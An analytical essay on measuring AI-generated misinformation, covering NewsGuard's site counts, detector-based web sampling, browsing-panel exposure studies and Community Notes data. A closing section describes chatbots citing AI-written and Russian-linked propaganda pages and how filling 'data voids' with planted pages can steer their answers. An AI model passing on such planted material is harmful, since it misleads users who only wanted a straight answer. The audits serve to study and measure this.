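NewsGuard's tracker lists these sites directly. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, set four criteria, and a site has to meet all of them:

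1. Clear evidence shows that AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
2. Strong evidence shows that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight.
3. An average reader could assume that human journalists write the site, for example because of its layout or name.
4. The site doesn't clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

None of the four criteria requires the site to publish anything false. Sadeghi and Arvanitis found that most of the original 49 sites didn't, though one announced that Joe Biden had died. A researcher who adds every site on the tracker to a list of unreliable domains therefore labels some sites by how they write rather than by their accuracy.

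NewsGuard found the first sites by searching Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service for phrases typical of chatbots. One site had published a headline beginning "Death News : Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt". Analysts then looked for similar phrases elsewhere on the site and ran articles through GPTZero.

This search produces few false alarms, because human journalists rarely write the error messages that language models produce. But it misses any site whose operator deletes those messages or uses a model that seldom refuses, even if the site publishes a thousand articles a day. NewsGuard also emailed the 29 sites that listed contact details, but only two confirmed using AI, and another later insisted that humans wrote all its articles.

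### More sites or more searching?

The latest published count, dated 17 March 2026, is 3,006 sites in 16 languages. The Guardian Nigeria gives the figure for December 2023, and O'Connor (2024), in *Watch Out*, the one for November 2024:

| Date | Sites found | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 49 | |
| December 2023 | About 600 | About 80 |
| November 2024 | 1,121 | About 50 |
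| March 2026 | 3,006 | About 120 |

NewsGuard's count of AI content sites is the number that exist multiplied by the share it finds. Suppose 1,000 sites exist in one year and analysts find 20% of them. The next year 1,500 exist, and analysts with better tools find 60%. The count rises 4.5-fold, from 200 to 900, although the true number has grown by half.

NewsGuard's search changed in this way. It now uses an automated system, built with Pangram Labs, that flags sites with a lot of AI text for analysts to review. When NewsGuard announced the system in March 2026, it said the count had more than doubled in a year. At 300 to 500 new sites a month, that increase would take only about three to six months, so the fast growth is probably recent, and the new software may explain much of it.

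The definition may also have changed. The March announcement lists three criteria and omits the lack of human oversight, which the tracker's own page still includes. Under those three criteria, a local newspaper that uses a lot of AI, edits the results and doesn't disclose it could qualify. There may be many such newspapers, because Russell and colleagues found that 94% of publishers in a sample of 200 articles with AI text did not disclose it.

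An earlier increase may come from combining two counts. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* reports that NewsGuard had identified 167 Russian-linked sites posing as local media, in addition to those on its tracker. O'Connor's total of 1,121 covers both content farms and disinformation operations. If it includes the 167, the other sites numbered about 950 and the tracker had hardly grown in the meantime.

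The total also seems to be cumulative, since NewsGuard reports how many sites it has identified "to date". If so, a site that closed in 2024 still counts in 2026, and the total can't show a decline in the number of active sites.

NewsGuard may miss many AI-written news sites. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. He started from Google Alerts, which in early 2024 began sending him to news sites he had never heard of, whose journalists turned out not to exist, Jordaan reports. Many of their articles were French translations of stories from outlets such as Politico and Euronews. Manach may use a looser definition than NewsGuard, but it would have to be very loose to explain the whole gap.

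To separate growth in the number of AI-written news sites from better searching, researchers could run the 2026 detection system on archived pages from 2024 and 2025 and compare the number of sites it finds in each year. They could also apply capture–recapture to NewsGuard's and Manach's lists of French sites to estimate how many sites both missed, although both searches probably favor sites that Google shows to readers.

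### The Storm-1516 sites

Some AI content sites exist to spread propaganda rather than to earn advertising money. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it lists (12%) to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Storm-1516 typically publishes an invented story on a site that poses as a news outlet, then spreads it through anonymous accounts on X. Euronews (2025) reports that the security company Recorded Future found at least 200 new fake media sites from the operation, all registered between January and September 2025, and that 141 of them posed as French outlets.

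The operation has since changed its methods, which could make the count misleading. Until mid-2025 it ran a large network of AI-powered sites that looked like local newspapers but didn't copy real ones, according to *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026). Since July 2025 it has repeatedly copied real outlets under similar addresses. In February 2026, for example, a newly registered site imitating the French outlet FranceSoir published forged emails about President Macron and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Posts spreading the story got 20.4 million views on X, and the site is already offline.

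A copy made to publish one forged story may not contain enough AI text to meet NewsGuard's first criterion. The number of Storm-1516 sites on the tracker could therefore stop growing even as the operation becomes more active. Huet and colleagues counted 12 false claims about France and Germany in the first half of 2025 and 18 in the second half.

### Sample new web pages at random

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a site. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues took 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 pages a month and took no more than one from each site, so a content farm with a million pages couldn't dominate the sample. They kept only English text and judged each page by its longest paragraph, which had to have at least 100 words.

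By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites in the sample were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT's release. The share written entirely by AI is lower, because the "AI-assisted" group includes text that a person wrote with some help from AI. An old site can enter the sample with a new page, so the 35% is better read as a share of new pages than of new sites.

Such figures depend heavily on definitions. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a paper on websites that consist mostly of machine-written text, cites a 2025 study in which Ahrefs found that 74% of 900,000 new pages included AI content. A page with one AI-written sentence can count towards the 74%, but the Internet Archive study would probably miss it unless the sentence was in the longest paragraph.

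Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors before choosing a newer version of Pangram. When they tested the same AI-written texts as plain text and inside web page code, Binoculars, one of the three detectors Ansari and colleagues used, flagged 100% of the plain texts but only 88.6% of the web pages. Pangram gave the same results for both formats. It also separated human from AI text perfectly in every test on texts longer than 50 words.

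These tests used only 20 human-written and 20 AI-written texts for each range of lengths. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 20 human-written texts means only that the false alarm rate is probably below 15%. The samples from before ChatGPT's release are better evidence of a low rate, because Pangram flagged almost none of those pages.

Pangram's misses are harder to rule out. It failed to detect text from two of OpenAI's older models, so the near-zero starting point may leave out some early AI text. The tests also stopped at models such as GPT-4o, and the detector may not do as well on text from models released since. If it now misses more, the true share is higher than the measured share.

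### Factual errors in the sample

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. They used a language model to extract up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked the claims against established sources. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27).

This is weak evidence that AI text is harmless. Each checker reviewed five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. With up to five claims per page, one extra false claim changes a month's error rate by at least 2.6 percentage points. With only 33 months of data, a correlation must be above about 0.34 or below about -0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

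The test also counts a claim as an error only if a checker could refute it. If a site invents a quote from a local shopkeeper, a checker will probably find nothing about it and choose "Not Enough Evidence". Russell and colleagues compared AI-written and human-written articles directly and found a large difference, but they studied newspapers, not the web as a whole.

### From all websites to news sites

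The 35% covers the whole web, including shops, company pages and travel blogs as well as news. If 3% of new websites present themselves as news outlets, the overall share could be 35% whether AI writes all of the news sites or none of them. Researchers therefore can't use the 35% as the AI-written share of news, or as evidence that a third of new news sites are content farms.

The same method could work for news sites. If they make up 3% of a monthly sample of 10,000 sites, the researcher would have about 300. She could identify them by hand, run the detector on several pages from each, and estimate the AI-written share to within about five percentage points. She could also rate the 300 sites for reliability to find how many of the AI-written ones publish falsehoods, which none of the three methods measures now. Her sample would still exclude any site the Internet Archive never saved, and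 a month-old content farm that few other sites link to is probably more likely than most to be missing.

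## Judge what a result says about AI misuse

Unlike counts of AI-written articles and sites, browsing records show whether anyone reads them. The records come from volunteers who let a survey company log the sites they visit. The study closest to this question is *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, which matched 6 million visits by 1,069 American adults to expert lists of unreliable sites. The researchers preregistered the study by filing their plan before the analysis, so they had less room to choose whichever method gave the most striking trend.

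About 16% of adults visited at least one unreliable site around the 2024 election, compared with 26% in 2020 and 44% in 2016 (Bruns, *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2020 and 2024 US Elections*, 2026). Ross Dahlke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison presented these results in June 2026. But in a poll of 1,000 people, 56% thought that a larger share of the public had visited such sites in 2024 than in 2020, and only 8% thought a smaller share had (Verasight, *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites around the 2024 election*, 2025).

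### Which lists produced the three figures

YouGov, a polling company, collected the data for all three elections, from four weeks before election day to one week after. The lists changed:

| Election | Adults | List of unreliable sites | Browsing recorded | Share who visited a listed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,525 | 490 sites from earlier research | Computers only | 44.3% |
| 2020 | 1,151 | 1,796 sites: those 490, another 66 from Allcott and colleagues, and 1,240 that NewsGuard rated as repeatedly publishing false content | Computers and phones | 26.2% |
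| 2024 | 1,069 | Sites from NewsGuard and from the lab of David Lazer, a co-author of Grinberg and colleagues, with a separate new list of AI content sites | Computers and phones | About 16% |

Moore and colleagues, who produced the 2020 figure, added NewsGuard's ratings because unreliable sites often disappear quickly and most of the 490 sites on the original list dated from the 2016 campaign. They also reran the 2020 analysis with those 490 sites alone. The gap between the two results measures how many people a four-year-old list misses. The same check for 2024 would compare 2024 visits against the 2020 list.

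How far to trust the latest fall depends on the date of the NewsGuard snapshot used to measure it. NewsGuard's database grew about fivefold between March 2019 and September 2024. If the team used a current snapshot for each election, the fall is fairly convincing, because it appeared even though the 2024 list was much longer. If the team applied one list from 2020 to both elections, some of the fall may come from the list missing newer sites.

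### Could exposure have stayed level since 2020?

The formula for links doesn't apply to reach, the share of people who visited at least one unreliable site. Missing sites lower measured reach only through people who visited no listed site at all:

true reach = share who visited a listed site + share who visited only unlisted unreliable sites

The share of adults who visited a listed site fell from 26% in 2020 to 16% in 2024. For true reach to have stayed level, the share who visited only unlisted sites would have to have risen by 10 percentage points, or about 107 people in a panel of 1,069. Even if that share was zero in 2020, about 12% of the adults who visited no listed site in 2024 (10 of 84 points) would have to have visited an unlisted one.

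Each of them would need only one such visit in five weeks. Those 107 visits out of 6 million would be too few to show up in any count of traffic, so the small audiences of most unlisted sites alone don't show that the result is right.

For the trend to be level, unlisted sites would still need a large audience. If their readers were as likely as everyone else to visit listed sites, the unlisted sites would have to reach 12% of all adults. If half of their readers also visited listed sites, they would have to reach 20%, more than all the listed sites together. A level trend therefore seems unlikely, although sampling error makes it more plausible. The 95% interval for 2020 runs from 22.5% to 29.8%. If the 2024 figure has a margin of about 3 points either way, the measured fall could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points, and at the low end unlisted sites would need to account for only 5 points.

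Dahlke's team could settle the matter by sampling people instead of links. They could draw 200 at random from the roughly 900 of 1,069 participants who visited no listed site, and rate every unlisted news-like domain those people visited. If true reach stayed at 26%, at least 24 of the 200 should have visited an unreliable site. If only 4 did, the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 5%, so unlisted sites would add at most 4 points to the 16% who visited listed ones. That would practically rule out reach having stayed level. If 30 did, reach in 2024 was nearer 29%, and the team would need the same sample from 2020, since the 2020 figure would rise too.

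The list of AI content sites allows a quicker, partial check. If 2% of adults visited a site on that list and no other unreliable site, they would account for a fifth of the 10 points.

Outsiders probably can't run these checks. Moore and colleagues withheld full browsing histories from their public data to protect participants' privacy. Most of the web addresses YouGov recorded in 2020 contained only the domain, which is enough to rate a site but not to identify the article someone read.

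### A smaller audience may read more

Adults who visited unreliable sites in 2024 did so more often than those who visited them in 2020, so total visits may not have fallen. In 2020, the average across the whole sample was about 6 visits per adult. Because only 16% of adults visited these sites in 2024, those visitors would have to average more than about 37 visits each to exceed the 2020 figure. If they did, a newspaper could accurately report either that fewer people see misinformation or that Americans visit unreliable sites more than before.

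People may also have moved to places that a browser plugin can't record. Facebook supplied 15.1% of visits to unreliable sites in 2016, 5.6% in 2020 and, by Bruns's account, about 3% most recently. Facebook may have shown fewer links to these sites, or people may now read the headline in their feed without clicking. Someone who sees a false headline in the Facebook app, or a false video on TikTok, doesn't appear in the data.

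Moore and colleagues found that visits to established news sites were about the same in 2016 and 2020, which suggests that the earlier fall was specific to unreliable sites and not part of a general decline in reading news in browsers. The same comparison matters for 2024, because participants made about 5,600 recorded visits each, down from 6,500 in 2020.

### What the list of AI content sites shows

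AI content sites reached more people in 2024 than in 2020, but made up a small fraction of all exposure to unreliable sites. Part of that rise comes from the method. A list of AI content sites compiled after ChatGPT's release contains few sites that were already running in 2020, and humans probably wrote the ones that were. The comparison shows that some people now read a new kind of site, but not whether they would otherwise have read older unreliable sites or reliable ones.

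The finding that AI content sites get a small fraction of visits to unreliable sites is less sensitive to gaps in the list. NewsGuard had found 1,075 AI content sites by October 2024, according to S&P Global (2024), and it probably missed many more. Suppose 2 of every 100 identified visits to unreliable sites went to AI content sites, and the list covered only a fifth of the traffic to AI content sites. They would then have had 10 visits out of 108, or 9%. Coverage would have to be as low as 2% for AI content sites to have had as many visits as all other unreliable sites combined.

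### The argument that fears are overblown

These results fit an argument that Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made in 2023, in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They think that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so making it cheaper to produce will change little. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. False stories were already plentiful and cheap before generative AI. Anyone who wanted one could easily find it.
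2. Most people nevertheless see very little misinformation, and a small minority consumes most of it.
3. That minority seeks it out because its members are strongly partisan or distrust institutions, which AI doesn't change.
4. Attention is limited, so extra false stories mostly compete with existing ones for the same readers.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also respond to the worry that AI will make misinformation more convincing. They argue that producers could already fake images with ordinary software, and often need only a real photo with a false caption. They add that reliable outlets can use AI to improve their work too. Another worry is that AI will tailor messages to each reader. They reply that targeting requires data about people and a way to reach them, which a text generator doesn't supply, and that tailored political messages have had limited effects.

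Domain lists are good for testing the second step. Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users in their 2016 panel accounted for 80% of exposure to unreliable sources, and the 2024 browsing data again show a smaller group visiting more often. But lists tend to pick up sites with a committed partisan readership first. If visits to other unreliable sites are spread thinly over millions of people, a list that omits those sites makes exposure look more concentrated than it is.

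A list can also test the fourth step if it includes the new sites. The evidence so far mostly supports Simon, Altay and Mercier. Hanley and Durumeric found that Reddit links to AI-written articles on unreliable sites barely rose as those sites published more such articles. AI content sites also received a small share of the 2024 traffic. A stronger test would compare the monthly output of AI content sites with their monthly visits. If output doubled several times while visits stayed flat, demand would probably be limiting their audience.

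The third step is to consider people's motives, which domain lists don't include. How readers reach a site can suggest why they came. Someone who searches for a site by name wants that site, while someone who taps a headline that Google recommends on a phone may only want something to read. Jordaan reports that many AI content sites get readers through such recommendations. More content from these sites can therefore expose people to misinformation they never looked for.

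The 2024 browsing data may show such a difference. Older adults and Republicans were more likely to visit the listed unreliable sites, but visitors to AI content sites showed no pronounced demographic differences. AI content sites could be reaching people outside the usual partisan audience, or the panel could have included too few of their visitors to detect a difference.

### Objections that visit counts can't settle

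*The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* contrasts the "overblown" view with work that expects AI to erode trust in institutions, flood political debate with persuasive text and reduce the labour that influence operations need. Needing less labour could matter even if total consumption of misinformation stayed the same, because an operator with one employee could compete with one that has fifty.

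A small audience can also do a lot of harm. Moore and colleagues estimated from their 2020 panel that nearly 68 million Americans made 1.5 billion visits to unreliable sites, and noted that this exposure could have contributed to political violence such as the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, Dahlke and Hancock (2025) combined data on 21 million website visits by 1,194 adults with two waves of surveys. People who visited unreliable sites were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won the 2020 election. This association doesn't prove that the sites changed anyone's mind, since people who already suspected fraud had more reason to visit them.

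The strongest objection to visit counts is that a story can spread far beyond the site that published it. DC Weekly, a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet, helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, according to Wack and colleagues. One, which claimed that President Zelenskyy of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, spread widely on social media. Most people who heard the claim could have done so without opening DC Weekly. Visits to the site may therefore be a poor measure of its effect, and it could look like a failure in a study of browsing.

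Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument therefore looks sound for visits to websites up to 2024. It is much less certain for stories that spread beyond the site that published them, and for readers who arrive through a recommendation or a chatbot.

### A change of owner a month before ChatGPT

Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, now X, is a confound, or second possible cause, in studies of AI's effect on links shared there. Musk took over on 27 October 2022, 34 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new management laid off staff, reinstated suspended accounts and dropped some content rules. Any of these changes could have made unreliable links more common without AI.

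Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues (2025), in *Declining information quality under new platform governance*, measured what happened. They used two sets of tweets from January 2022 to April 2023, a 10% sample of all tweets and the tweets of 1.6 million US users matched to voter records. For each month they averaged the NewsGuard scores of the linked sites, then modelled the trend before and after the takeover:

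| | US voters | 10% sample of all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before the takeover | Rising 0.34 points a month | Rising 0.08 points a month |
| Immediate change at the takeover | −1.45 points | −1.39 points |
| Average score afterwards | Falling 0.37 points a month | Falling 0.27 points a month |
| Links to sites scoring 60 or more | Down 27.8% | Down 16.6% |
| Links to sites scoring below 60 | Down 23.0% | Down 0.3% |

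The last two rows show that the share of unreliable links rose from late 2022 because people posted fewer links to reliable sites, while the number of links to unreliable ones fell or stayed about the same. A researcher who saw only the share might attribute the rise to ChatGPT, but a wave of AI-written misinformation on listed sites would more likely have raised the number of unreliable links.

The timing helps only a little in separating the effect of the takeover from that of ChatGPT. November 2022 is the only full month between the takeover and ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain a drop already visible in that month's average. From December on, either event could contribute. Özturan and colleagues also moved the assumed date of the break by one, two and three months in each direction, and found a significant effect only at the takeover or later. This makes it unlikely that the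 decline began before the takeover, but a break one month later falls almost exactly on ChatGPT's release. The US midterm elections on 8 November are a third possible cause.

The data also can't rule out a contribution from new sites. Only 19% of tweets with links in the larger sample, and 21% among US voters, matched a site NewsGuard had rated. Links to AI content sites that nobody had rated yet would be in the rest. The series ends in April 2023 because X cut off the researchers' access the following month.

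Comparing X with a platform that did not change hands, much as Allcott and colleagues compared Facebook with Twitter, would help separate the effect of AI from that of the takeover. If the unreliable share also rose on Reddit and Facebook from December 2022, a general cause such as AI would become more plausible. If it rose only on X, the takeover would be the better explanation. Running a text detector on the linked articles would add direct evidence, since an increase in human-written articles can't come from ChatGPT.

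### AI images and video

A domain list can only classify posts that contain links, so it misses fake photographs posted directly on X. Two studies instead used Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write and vote on.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts with notes that users had rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to check whether each note described the post as AI-generated, and found 6,024 such posts (7.3%). Over half of these had an image and a third had a video.

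After adjusting for topic, follower count and other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues found that the AI-generated posts got about 16% more reposts and 12% more views than other misleading posts. A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts low on believability, compared with 62% of the others. Views are therefore a poor measure of how many people the AI-generated posts deceived, especially since these posts were more often entertainment.

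*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers notes about images and video up to January 2026. AI-generated images appeared in 16.3% of 66,135 pairs of a note and an image post, and AI-generated video appeared in 12.8% of 86,131 pairs with video. Real images or video with a false description were far more common, at 60.2% of the image pairs and 75.6% of the video pairs. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of posts as among all the image posts.

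The 7.3% and 16.3% figures don't show that the AI share doubled, because the first includes text-only posts. Without those, Drolsbach and colleagues' data has about 5,260 AI-generated posts among 58,380 with media, or 9%. The later study's combined figure for images and video is about 14%. That study covers another year but also includes notes that users had not rated helpful, so only part of the difference is probably growth.

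The monthly counts within the 2026 study are better evidence of growth. Notes about AI-generated images and video rose steadily, while notes about edited media stayed roughly stable. If the rise came only from more people writing notes, notes about edited media should have increased too. The stable count also suggests that AI images haven't simply replaced edited ones.

Community Notes also miss cases, because a post enters the data only if a user notices it and writes a note. The rating stage can then overrepresent AI-generated videos, which had a 36% chance of getting a note that reached a verdict, compared with about 30% for other misleading videos. If 10% of the videos with notes were AI-generated, about 12% of those with a verdict would be. AI images, however, could be increasingly undercounted. Chrysidis and colleagues found that automated detectors have become worse at telling AI images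 from real ones as image generators have improved. If people have the same trouble, more AI images will escape notice over time, and the count will drift downwards as it does with an ageing domain list.

Neither study measures misinformation as a share of everything people see on X. The AI share of misleading posts can rise because AI images became more common or because other misleading posts became rarer.

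### AI content sites read through chatbots

Chatbots that search the web can pass on material from an AI content site to someone who never visits it, and browsing records show only the visit to the chatbot. Researchers have therefore asked several chatbots questions and checked the sources they cite.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots, which cited 26,266 different pages. The text detector Pangram could judge the 19,154 pages whose text the researchers managed to retrieve, and it labeled about 16% of them AI-generated. The shares differed widely by chatbot:

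| Chatbot | Share of cited pages that were AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share of AI-written pages may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages cited and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%. But an AI-written page can be accurate, so neither figure measures misinformation.

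*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) measured the reliability of the sites that chat assistants cite. The researchers asked chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, then matched the cited domains mainly to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Non-credible sites made up 2.3% of citations for GPT-4o, 2.0% for GPT-5, 1.1% for Qwen Chat and 0.7% for Perplexity. GPT-4o's figure was 2.7% when the person asking seemed to believe the claim and 1.8% when the person was checking it.

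Despite those low percentages, many conversations included a disinformation source, because one answer can cite a dozen or more sources. About 14% of conversations with GPT-4o and 15% with GPT-5 included at least one. On the Russia–Ukraine war, the four systems cited about 130 such sources, and roughly three-quarters of them had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

Vykopal and colleagues excluded unrated domains from their percentages. If a chatbot cites 1,000 sources, of which 800 are rated and 16 of those are non-credible, the reported figure is 2%. If 20 of the 200 unrated sources are also non-credible, the true figure is 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%. This omission could be serious because chatbots cite many obscure sites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, 59% of the cited domains appeared only once, and 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most cited domains. Rating a random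 sample of the unrated citations would show how much the omission changes the figure.

Chatbots also weaken the argument that demand limits misinformation. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes research that attributes chatbots' citations of planted propaganda more to "data voids", questions on which little reliable material exists, than to wholesale manipulation of the web. The paper's example is a referendum in Iceland, where many questions have few or no trustworthy pages in Icelandic. Someone could fill that gap with a few hundred AI-written pages, and a voter who only wanted a straight answer might then get propaganda. Neither audit measures how many people receive such answers.

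### Match the claim to the evidence

Even a perfectly measured trend can't show AI's effect on exposure, because that depends on what would have happened without AI. Suppose the true share of adults who visited an unreliable site fell from 26% to 16%. If it would have fallen to 14% without AI, then AI increased exposure by 2 percentage points, even though exposure declined overall. To estimate the 14%, a researcher needs to compare places, topics or platforms that AI reached at different times or to different degrees, and that were otherwise following similar trends.

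The table applies this to some common claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of missing sites |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has not increased misinformation" | An estimate of the trend without AI, and separate measures for links, images, video and chatbot answers | New sites missing from the list can hide a rise, so a flat or falling trend is weak support unless a fresh sample of unlisted domains for each period shows stable coverage |
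| "AI has increased misinformation" | The same estimate, with other causes ruled out, such as the sale of Twitter | They usually make a real rise look too small, but a list that is still catching up can create a false one |
| "AI sites are exploding" | Counts of active sites at several dates, all made with the same search method and definition | Sites that older searches missed and newer ones find make growth look faster than it is |
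| "AI sites have no audience" | Visits, views in recommendation feeds and chatbot citations for a sample of sites that doesn't depend on somebody having noticed them | Readers of missing sites count as zero, so the total is too low, but the average per site may be too high because popular sites are easier to find |
| "Fewer people see misinformation than in 2020" | Reach in both years, with ratings for the unlisted sites visited by people who visited no listed one | Only people whose every visit was to an unlisted site are lost, so the bias is small if new sites share the old sites' readers |
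| "Chatbots rarely cite unreliable sites" | Ratings for a random sample of the unrated domains they cite | Leaving out unrated domains can make the share too low or too high, depending on how many of them are unreliable |
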